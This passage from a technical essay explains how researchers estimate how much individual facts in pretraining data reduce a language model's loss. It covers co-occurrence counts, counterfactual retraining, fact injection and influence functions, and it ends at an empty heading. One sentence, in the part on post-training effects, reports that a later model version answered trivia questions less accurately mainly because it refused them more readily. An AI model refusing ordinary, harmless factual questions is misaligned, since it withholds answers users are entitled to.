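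Only the first mention of the fact in each document counts, because the predictor can copy later ones. If the year comes before the museum's name, as in "In 1887 the city opened the…", the fact helps predict the name instead of the year, and the saving may be different.

A researcher can estimate the saving with a trained model that has learned the fact, for example by measuring its loss on the year in real documents before and after replacing the museum's name with an invented one. The difference between the two losses approximates the saving, but real documents contain other clues to the answer, such as a reference to the museum's centenary. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) avoids this problem by training models on synthetic biographies in which a model can predict certain tokens only if it has learned about the person. The loss on those tokens therefore measures knowledge directly.

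The 33% in the example comes from a check by Kandpal and colleagues. They took 300 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and read one randomly chosen matched document for each. The document contained enough information to answer the question in 33% of cases, and some relevant information but not enough in another 27%. The other 40% were false matches.

The partly relevant documents also add to the score, even though they do not state the fact. A text about the museum's first exhibition might mention 1887 without calling it the founding year, and a predictor with the fact would assign that date a higher probability. If the fact saved 1 bit on each of 270 such documents, they would add about 9% to the museum's score.

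With 300 documents, the sampling error on the 33% is about 5 percentage points either way. But the 33% is an average over many facts, and a single fact can be far from it. For example, a huge number of documents mention both Paris and France but have nothing to do with which city is the capital. An accurate score therefore requires a separate sample for each fact. For ranking facts, an error of a factor of two or three is often tolerable, because the number of relevant documents for a TriviaQA question mostly ranges from 100 to 100,000.

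### What the counts predicted in 2022

Kandpal and colleagues ran the linker DBpedia Spotlight on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text came from Wikipedia and four web-based collections, including the Pile, the English part of ROOTS, and C4. The team then compared the counts with the accuracy of two model families trained on the same collections, GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion). Each model received four example questions with answers and had to answer a fifth from memory.

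Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents in every model they tested. BLOOM-176B, the largest, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly at around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% at around 10,000. It was also over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents. Results on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, followed the same pattern.

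The researchers also tested whether the models were simply better on famous subjects, regardless of whether the documents linked subject and answer. They counted documents that mentioned only the subject and documents that mentioned only the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The single-name counts seem to have correlated with accuracy only because famous names appear together more often than obscure ones.

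Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, such as bad wording. But people, unlike the models, were most accurate on the Natural Questions items with few relevant documents. The annotators could see the background text, so this tests reading rather than memory, though it does suggest that the rare questions are clear enough. A second test is more direct because it uses the same models. When GPT-Neo models received a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, they also did better on rare facts than on common ones.

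The strongest evidence came from retraining. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while the two were about equally poor on questions that had few.

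This makes it likely that the documents cause the accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sentences that state each fact. Deleting whole documents also removes everything else they contain about Dante and Florence, and losing 30% of the corpus made the second model slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had removed. Documents about rare facts may still have taught the model something, even though deleting them made little difference to accuracy. If deleting them had raised the loss on the right answer from 6 bits to 9, both models would probably have answered wrongly.

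The study also estimated how large a model would need to be to answer questions about rare facts well. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵, for competitive accuracy on rare facts.

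Later data support the straight-line trend better than the extrapolation to 10¹⁸. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li finds that each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy on a set of factual questions. But the slope depends on the questions, and the line cannot continue past 100% accuracy. The 10¹⁸ figure is best read as a measure of how slowly one family of models improved on one set of questions.

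### Accuracy follows the logarithm, the score follows the count

Accuracy grows far more slowly than the number of relevant documents. When the count rises a thousandfold, from 10 to 10,000, BLOOM-176B's accuracy slightly more than doubles. It gains roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase, or 3 points for each doubling, so going from 10 documents to 20 helps about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000. This is why Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger corpora would help much. At this rate, a corpus five times as large, with every fact five times as common, would add only about 7 points.

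The relevance score, by contrast, is proportional to the count if each occurrence saves the same number of bits. The table compares accuracy with the relevance score. The accuracies for 100 and 1,000 documents are interpolated on the logarithmic line, and the values in the last column hold if the fact saves 7 bits in every document.

| Relevant documents | Accuracy of BLOOM-176B | Loss saved over the corpus |
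|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 70 bits |
| 100 | about 35% | 700 bits |
| 1,000 | about 45% | 7,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 55% | 70,000 bits |

The difference arises mainly because a question set includes each fact once, however common it is, while a common fact comes up thousands of times in pretraining and the score counts every occurrence. The score measures how much a model could gain from knowing a fact, rather than whether a particular model has learned it, which is what accuracy measures. Using accuracy in place of the score would suggest that a fact with 10,000 documents matters about twice as much as one with 10, when it matters a thousand times as much.

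Accuracy differs from loss even for a single occurrence of a fact, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, whereas loss depends on how much probability the right answer gets. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 early in training and 0.3 later, while a wrong answer stays ahead at 0.32. The loss has fallen from 10 bits to 1.7, but the model still gets the question wrong. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the wrong one, and if it does so by rising to 0.35, that saves only another 0.2 bits.

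Average accuracy can also rise gradually even if accuracy on each individual fact jumps from unknown to known. If the number of appearances needed to learn a fact varies widely between facts, the average over a few hundred of them still rises smoothly.

Training after pretraining can also change accuracy. Li reports that the accuracy of Claude Opus models fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8, and attributes most of the drop to the later version refusing questions more readily. This test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but a refusal is not evidence of how well the model predicted text in pretraining.

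### Counts and accuracy in later models

Several groups have repeated the comparison on models with open training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, used OLMo-7B, whose developers released its training corpus, Dolma, and copies of the model saved during training. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents in which subject and answer co-occur. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was already 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training, and was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion.

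*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also uses OLMo models and Dolma, along with an older model trained on the Pile. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper finds that a fact's frequency strongly predicts both whether a model recalls the fact and whether a linear map inside the model can take the subject to the answer.

*Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) used the largest set of facts, testing four models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on 12,468 of them. Three of the models were trained for the study on 1.5 trillion tokens, and the fourth was an open model. The models were asked about each fact in 20 wordings, 20 times per wording. The logarithm of the co-occurrence count explained 68% to 75% of the variation in accuracy between groups of facts with similar counts.

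In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia. They measured how often a fact appears by counting the sentences, rather than documents, that contain both its subject and its answer. The models chose the right answer from a list 79% to 89% of the time for facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% of the time for the rest. The larger models outperformed the smaller ones mainly on the rarer facts.

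These studies leave little doubt that the dependence held for open models in 2025, but the training data of the largest current models is not public. One workaround is to use counts from another corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did for GPT-3. The five collections they had processed ranked TriviaQA facts very similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applies counts from Dolma mainly to OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and then to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose training data has an unknown overlap with Dolma.

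Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. They ran two tests on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. In the first test, the model was given the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and had to either continue it or answer a question about what came next. If it succeeded in most attempts at either task, they classed the fact as encoded. In the second test, the model had to answer four questions without the text. Two of these questions asked for the subject instead of the answer.

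Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could answer all four questions directly for 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed that gap to 12.5 points.

The dependence persists in at least some frontier models of early 2026, but its size varies greatly with the test. The first test is much closer to pretraining and shows only a small gap, so question accuracy may exaggerate how much worse a large model predicts text about rare facts. But some of the contrast comes from the scoring, because passing the first test requires success on one of two tasks, while passing the second requires success on all four questions. Even the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia is also well documented compared with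 a village's altitude that appears on only one municipal web page.

Li covers 201 models released up to mid-2026 and finds much steeper declines. On the most obscure of its seven tiers of questions, even the best models answer only about 22% to 28% correctly. But the tiers depend mostly on which reference models could answer each question, so some of the decline from tier to tier results from how the tiers are defined. The results are therefore good evidence that large models still lack many facts, but weaker evidence that frequency is the reason. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also states that the dependence on frequency persists as models grow, but the studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024.

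### Where counts go wrong

Some co-occurrences are pure chance. Suppose a person's name appears in 10,000 paragraphs out of a billion, and the name of a town in one paragraph in a thousand. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would still share about 10 paragraphs. A count of 12 would then be no evidence that any text links them, whereas a count of 1,000 would be a hundred times what chance predicts. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* corrects for this by replacing the raw count with

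I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [ P(s, o) / (P(s) P(o)) ],

where P(s) and P(o) are the shares of paragraphs that contain the subject and the answer, and P(s, o) is the share that contain both.

This has nearly the same form as p_f × s_f. The first factor is a frequency, and the logarithm is the number of bits by which the subject's presence makes the answer less surprising. In the example with 1,000 shared paragraphs, that is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The implied baseline is crude, though, because it uses only how common the answer is in the corpus. A real predictor given the words "was born in" already assigns more probability to places.

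The correction raised the share of variation explained to between 78% and 84%, and a further adjustment for model size raised it to between 84% and 86%. These figures describe averages over groups of facts. For a single fact, the typical error of the final version was still 21 to 24 percentage points. The formula also can't remove associations that are real but irrelevant. For example, a politician who represented a town for thirty years will appear in far more paragraphs with it than chance predicts, even if she was born elsewhere.

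Other errors make the count too low. A biography may name its subject once and then continue "he was born in Florence". Christoph and colleagues allow for alternative names but require both names in the same sentence, so they would miss this statement. Counting documents that contain both names would catch it, but would also produce more false matches. Paraphrase is harder to deal with. A text may refer to "the poet's native city on the Arno" without naming Florence. The fact still saves loss there, but on the words "on the Arno", which a search for the answer would not find.

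Copies raise a different problem. If a thousand websites reprint the same press release about the museum, the count goes up by a thousand. Each copy is part of the corpus, and a predictor without the founding year would have a higher loss on each one. But a model that has memorised the press release can complete its sentences from the wording alone, so knowing the fact saves little more loss. Whether the copies belong in the score therefore depends on whether the predictor's background information includes the text of the release. The number of copies is also a poor guide to what a model can do with a fact. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* cites earlier work in which Allen-Zhu and Li stressed that models need varied training text to retrieve facts well, and it removes duplicate documents and sentences before training and counting.

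The number of occurrences also doesn't measure how easy the answer is to guess. Knowing which of the seven continents a country belongs to can save at most 2.8 bits for a predictor that would otherwise guess evenly, and usually much less, since the country's name is often a strong clue. A founding year with the same count may save three times as much. Accuracy is also higher than the count would suggest when answers are easy to guess. Liu and colleagues found that the facts OLMo-7B recalled despite low counts were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion.

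Many of these surprising successes were in languages other than English. The model correctly answered 384 questions in Catalan, but only 7 in English, about facts with counts below the level that best separated known from unknown facts. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to transfer: the model learned the fact from English text and could use it in Catalan. Names spelled alike in both languages make this easier. A count limited to Catalan documents therefore leaves out much of the text the model learned the fact from.

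In the extreme case, a model recalls a fact that has no matching text at all. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with a count of zero, on the grounds that the linker had probably made a mistake, so their results cannot show how common this is. Christoph and colleagues kept them. They fitted a curve to the probability that a model answers correctly when subject and answer share x sentences:

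F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α).

L₀ is an error rate that no amount of text can remove, x₀ sets the starting point, and α describes how quickly a given model learns. The best fit had L₀ = 0.00 and x₀ = 0.88. At x = 0 the curve gives 1 − 0.88, so it implies that every model answers about 12% of questions correctly with no matching sentence in its training data. For the best of the eight models, the curve rises to 34% at 10 sentences, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. The gains per tenfold increase are thus fairly even but shrinking, close to a logarithm over this range. (The curve is too low for common facts. The same model scored 85% on facts with 1,024 sentences or more.)

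Christoph and colleagues suggest that the 12% may come from sentences their search missed, from related facts that contain useful information, and from educated guesses. Random choices could also account for some of it, because their test asks the model to choose from a fixed list of answers. If the search missed sentences that state the fact, the fact appears more often than the count suggests, and its score should go up. If the model inferred the answer from other facts, the count may be right, and the fact adds little for a predictor that already has the others. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher has to search the corpus again for the missing statements, or remove the text that could have supplied the answer and retrain the model.

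## Measuring the score by training with and without the fact

The most direct way to measure a fact's score, called counterfactual retraining, is to train one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus without the text that carries the fact, then compare their losses. This measures the loss saved rather than assuming it, as a count does, and can show whether a model worked out an answer from other text. But training is expensive, and one fact changes the total loss too little to detect. Researchers therefore compare the models on text that states the fact, or remove many facts at once.

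### The procedure

To score the founding year of the museum that opened in 1887, a researcher would take these steps.

1. Decide which text carries the fact. The narrowest choice is the sentences that contain both the museum's name and the year, and the widest is every document that mentions the museum.
2. Delete that text, or replace the names in it with placeholders.
3. Fill the gap with unrelated text of the same length, so that all the models train on the same number of tokens.
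4. Train several models on each corpus with different random seeds. The seeds determine the initial parameters and the order of the documents.
5. Compute every model's loss on the same held-out text, and subtract the average loss with the fact from the average loss without it.

The held-out text must still contain the fact, but neither training corpus may include that text. If the full corpus included it, the model trained on that corpus could complete the sentences from memory, and the difference in loss would partly measure memorized wording.

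Retraining also settles the prior and the background information, which the definition of the score leaves open. A model trained without the year learns to spread its probability over plausible years, so the researcher does not have to choose a prior. The background information is whatever the model learns from the rest of the corpus. The score therefore applies to one type of model and one corpus, rather than to an ideal predictor.

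### Why total loss cannot reveal a single fact

Two models trained on the same text with different seeds end up with slightly different losses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the text varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three separately drawn pools of a billion tokens showed less variation, with standard deviations from 0.00021 to 0.00318 depending on the training settings. If these losses are in natural-log units, as is usual, the standard deviations across the two papers range from about 0.0003 to 0.012 bits per token.

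Even the lowest figure is three million times the obscure fact's score of 10⁻¹⁰ bits per token in the earlier example. With n runs on each corpus and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). If σ is the lowest figure, reducing the standard error to half the obscure fact's score would take about 70 trillion runs on each corpus. For the widely mentioned fact, with a score of 5 × 10⁻⁶, it would take about 29,000. Larger models trained on more text may vary less, but the variation would have to shrink by a factor of millions to measure the obscure fact's score with only a few runs.

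Using the same seeds for both corpora does not solve the problem. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixing one of the two seeds hardly reduced the variation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated stretches of training from the same starting model, with the same text in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute the differences to how training distributes work over many processors. Some runs also go wrong. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of models and found that most developed very similarly, but a few were outliers. A single pair of runs could include one of these outliers.

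The test text can also be too small. The obscure fact matters at one position in 10¹¹, so a test set of 100 million tokens has about a one in a thousand chance of containing such a position.

### Measuring only where the fact matters

Because R(f) = p_f × s_f, a researcher can measure the saving where the fact comes up and get its frequency from the corpus:

R(f) ≈ p_f × (L_without − L_with),

where the two losses are averages over held-out statements of the fact. Suppose the models trained on the full corpus have an average loss of 1.5 bits on the museum's founding year and the models trained without it have 8 bits. (These losses are invented.) The saving is 6.5 bits. If the loss on the year varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 bit, five runs on each corpus give a standard error of about 0.6 bits, or a tenth of the saving. With 440 statements in 10¹² tokens, the score is about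 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token.

The measured saving is a little below the 7 bits assumed in the count-based estimate, because these models have not learned the year perfectly. The method misses the small savings in related text that never states the fact. It also works poorly for a fact that appears on a single page, since holding that page out removes the fact from both corpora. The researcher must then write new test sentences, and their wording may not resemble anything in the training distribution.

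Removing many facts at once can produce a measurable change in total loss. If their savings added up, a million facts with the museum's score would save about 0.003 bits per token, ten times the lowest noise figure. This gives a score only for the group.

A more useful design combines the two methods. Each training run leaves out a random half of a long list of facts, and the researcher measures the loss on each fact's own test sentences. With ten runs, each fact is present in about five and absent from the rest, so the researcher can use the same ten runs to compare the loss with and without every fact on the list. The other facts in the training data also vary from run to run, so the result for each fact is an average over many combinations of them.

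### What happens when researchers remove the text

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, considered retraining "highly impractical" and tried to estimate its result from existing models and text. They drew a graph of their assumptions about how facts, texts and predictions affect one another, and used it to decide which cases to compare. For example, the browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They compared how often a model names each company, including in sentences that call for a different answer, such as "Safari was sold to". Appearing most often with the subject made a name 18.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen by BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks. The presence of the exact sentence in the training text made its answer only about 3 points more likely.

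These estimates are valid only if the graph includes everything that affects both the text and the predictions. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. Retraining avoids it, because the researcher decides what changes in the text.

Nadkarni and colleagues reduced the compute needed by retraining only short stretches. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training text and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) are public. They chose facts that a model first answered correctly at an early checkpoint and kept answering correctly afterwards. They went back to a slightly earlier point, replaced the relevant documents in the next 150 to 500 training steps with unrelated ones, and trained again. More than 96% of the replacement documents had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals. They ran each version five times.

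Documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer made up 0.5% to 4.7% of all documents. Replacing them lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always guessing the most common answer for that type of question. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer stopped the model from learning these facts at all, but this affected 17% to 44% of documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop.

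These models had already trained on earlier text that still contained the facts, and Nadkarni and colleagues recognise that this may explain some of the remaining accuracy. The remaining accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that co-occurrence accounts for only part of how models learn facts.

Their experiments with multiple-choice exam questions also show how noisy results for single questions are. In the original run, the models had answered all the chosen questions correctly. When the researchers repeated the training on unaltered text, the models got only 78% to 90% right, depending on the model and question set. Replacing the 1,000 documents that best matched each question in a keyword search lowered accuracy much more in some cases. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48%. Guessing would give about 25%.

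Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a whole corpus instead of a short stretch of text. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, asking it to pick the right answer from five similar candidates. Before training on any Persian, the model scored 26%.

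| Persian training text | Share of tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The random removal served as a control. It took out nearly as much text as removing all mentions of the subjects, yet accuracy did not fall, so having less training text does not explain the lower scores after the other removals. Training on the complete Persian corpus had raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing the sentences with both names eliminated about a third of that gain, and removing every mention of the subject eliminated about two thirds.

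Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learned many of the facts from consecutive sentences, where one names the subject and the next gives the answer. Sentence-level counts miss such statements too. A researcher who removes only the sentences that name both the subject and the answer will underestimate the saving, because the second model can still learn the fact from the statements that remain.

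These studies measure accuracy, which is whether the model ranked the right answer first, but the formula for the score requires a number of bits. The same experiments could provide that number if researchers also recorded the probability the model gave to the right answer.

### Replacing every name

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to remove nearly all facts about named things from the training text. They replaced each name of a person, place, organisation or the like with a placeholder that stays the same throughout a document, so a text about Barack Obama might become a text about PERSON184. They left numbers and dates unchanged, then trained pairs of models with the same architecture and amount of data, one on the original text and one on the altered text.

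In one experiment they varied the share of detected names that they replaced. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Their average accuracy on two sets of questions, without any supporting text, was:

| Share of detected names replaced | Accuracy without supporting text |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Half | 20.9% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% |
| All | 2.9% |

The fact has to be removed from early in training, because a short period of training without it doesn't produce a good substitute for a model that never had it. When a normally trained model was trained further on anonymised text, its accuracy fell only to 28.5%.

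With 10 billion tokens of training in this study, the final loss on held-out text was 0.95 for the ordinary model and 2.26 for the anonymised one, a gap of about 1.9 bits per token. This gap isn't the score of a very large group of facts, because each model predicted its own version of the text. The anonymised model had to predict placeholders, which include an arbitrary label from a set of 100. If the labels are random, predicting a new one adds up to log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of loss, even for a model that has learned every fact about Obama. To measure a score, both models would have to predict the same text with the real names in it. But the anonymised model has hardly encountered names, so it would predict them badly even where no particular fact is involved.

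### Adding invented facts

A researcher can also make up a fact and add it to the training data, instead of removing an existing one. Because the fact is invented, no other text can reveal it, and the model from before the addition serves as the one without the fact. Chang, Park and colleagues used this design in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They wrote 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, and resumed training from checkpoints at three different stages. Some models received a passage once. Others received it ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical words or paraphrased each time. Ordinary training then continued.

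After each training step, the researchers measured the log probability the model gave to a phrase missing from a test sentence. A rise in this log probability is a reduction in loss. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some paraphrased it, and others required the model to combine information from several of its sentences.

The log probability jumped soon after each exposure and then declined. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure. Identical repetition produced larger gains at first, but they faded faster. For test sentences copied from the passage, the gain in the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle stage decayed at a rate of 0.25 after identical repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases. By 2,000 steps, the improvement was similar under both methods.

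The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but models that had trained on more text gained no more than models at earlier stages. The gains faded faster when the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update, was a sixteenth of the usual size.

This matters for the score because the saving per occurrence depends on when it is measured. The saving is larger just after an exposure than at a typical later occurrence. For a finished model, the relevant figure is the saving at the end of training, after exposures spaced as they are in real text. Injection experiments can measure this saving for any chosen spacing. However, an invented fact has no natural frequency, so these experiments can measure s_f under chosen conditions but not p_f.

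Nadkarni and colleagues also ran a version with real documents. They took facts and questions that a model had originally learned at one point in training, and moved relevant documents into the stretch just before that point. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the selected SciQ questions from 12% to 59%. Moving documents that mentioned both subject and answer also raised accuracy on facts about named things, but not to 100%, so moving these documents does not guarantee that a model learns a fact earlier.

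The wording of the added text affects what the model learns. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on synthetic text easily learn that two names go together when the names explicitly appear together. That knowledge was enough for simple questions but transferred poorly to questions requiring reasoning. Text that only implied the connection produced knowledge that transferred better. The saving may therefore be much larger on sentences that closely resemble the added text than on average across the varied ways real documents use the fact.

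### What removal misses

A model can sometimes recover a removed fact from the text that remains. If the corpus no longer gives the museum's founding year but mentions its centenary in 1987, a capable model can work out 1887. The measured saving will then be small. It correctly reflects how much the direct statements add to the rest of the corpus, but underestimates how much the model uses the fact. To measure that use, the researcher also has to remove the references to the centenary.

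The same problem arises across languages. In Oji and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without any Persian mention of the subjects correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the questions it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong. For the English model without Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. Some knowledge had therefore passed from English to Persian, although most had not. Anonymisation is also incomplete. Cohen and colleagues estimate that their name detector missed 10% to 13% of names, and descriptions such as "the 44th President" can identify a person without a name.

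Removing a fact can also lower the loss on other text. A model with limited capacity may use the freed capacity to store something else, and the replacement documents teach it new facts. Suppose the museum's founding year saves 3 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token, and a model trained without it learns another fact that saves 2 × 10⁻⁹. The difference in total loss is then 1 × 10⁻⁹, while the loss on statements about the museum still reflects the full saving. The smaller figure is the model's net benefit from having the fact in its corpus. The larger figure is closer to R(f), which holds the predictor's other information fixed.

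Cohen and colleagues found a possible large-scale example. Models trained on anonymised text were better at answering questions from a supplied passage, with average accuracy rising from 43.1% to 48.1% on four sets of factual tasks. Other ways of corrupting the training text, such as masking random tokens, helped only marginally. This suggests that a model with fewer stored facts learns to rely more on its context, which could lower its loss wherever a document supplies the answer. But the models were trained further on each task before testing, and the test passages were anonymised, so the results do not show that loss on ordinary text would fall.

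Replacement text can also make the model worse. In another version of their experiment, Oji and colleagues replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral sentences that kept only its name. Accuracy fell to 28.0%, compared with 32.4% when they deleted the sentences. They suggest that the repetitive sentences may have weakened what the model had learned in English, or that duplicated text lowered the model's quality in general. Either effect would make the removed facts appear to save more loss than they do, so the replacement should be ordinary, varied text about something else.

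## Estimating the score with influence functions

Retraining the model for every fact takes too much compute, so researchers often estimate the outcome from one trained model. An influence function is a gradient-based estimate of how a loss would change if someone removed a training example and retrained the model. It is one method of training data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Published studies use influence functions to find which documents lower the loss on one fact. The relevance score instead measures how much one fact lowers the loss on all text. Replacing the one fact with all text in the usual formula doesn't work, because the result is zero for every fact.

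### From removing a document to a formula

Hampel developed influence functions for statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation here follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on document z when the model has parameters θ, and L(θ) is the average loss over all n training documents. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimize L.

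1. Give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero. (The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases.) The new parameters θ_ε therefore satisfy ∇L(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of L, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Solving gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).
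4. Choose a query q, such as a sentence that states a fact. Its loss changes at the rate ∇ℓ(q, θ*)ᵀ (dθ/dε).
5. Multiply by −1/n to get the effect of removing z:

rise in the loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

A positive value means that document z helped the model predict query q. The value is large when training on z and training on q would move the same parameters in the same direction. The Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains those parameters. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, removing one document hardly moves the parameters in that direction.

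The formula can be very accurate in simple cases. Suppose the training data are 99 zeros and one 1. The model has one parameter θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 0.01. The gradient on the 1 is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 1 raises the loss on it by 0.99²/100 = 0.0098. Retraining without the 1 gives θ = 0 and raises that loss from 0.49005 to 0.5, an increase of 0.00995, so the estimate is 1.5% too low.

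Neural networks break the assumptions behind the derivation. Developers rarely train them to a minimum, and their loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse of H doesn't exist or gives misleading values. The standard fix is to replace H with a matrix that has positive curvature in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that after such fixes, the formula no longer estimates the effect of removal and retraining.

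In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes the effect of changing a document's weight while keeping the network close to its trained state. Agreement with that function shows that the numerical shortcuts work, but not that the estimates match the result of retraining from scratch.

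### What the methods put in place of the Hessian

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store or invert, so practical methods replace it with a smaller approximation.

Gradient similarity (GradSim) leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients as if the loss were equally curved in every direction. This requires the least computation, but directions in which most gradients are large, such as those that reflect common words, can dominate the comparison.

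*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method developed at Google DeepMind. (This is Tyler Chang, not the Hoyeon Chang of the earlier experiments with invented facts.) TrackStar measures which directions the gradients of training passages and queries usually take, and shrinks the gradients' components in those directions. If every query has the form "X was born in the city of", the gradients share a large component that reflects this wording, and shrinking it leaves more of what is specific to X. TrackStar also divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size during training, compresses the whole gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, and scales the result to length one. The compressed gradients for the 365 million passages of C4, a web corpus, still take up 87 terabytes.

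K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature itself. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which records how the gradients vary when the next tokens are drawn from the model's own predictions instead of from the text. K-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the full matrix has 10¹² entries. The independence assumption lets K-FAC replace that part with two matrices of a million entries each. A variant called EK-FAC corrects the result with one more pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, but in a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, the correction barely changed the ranking of documents (rank correlation of at least 0.97).

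Other shortcuts made more difference in that comparison. To save memory, Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients of both queries and training sentences by random projection. On a few dozen queries about grammar, the rankings from the two approaches correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75. Two researchers who both report "influence" may therefore be reporting quite different numbers.

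### From one query to all text

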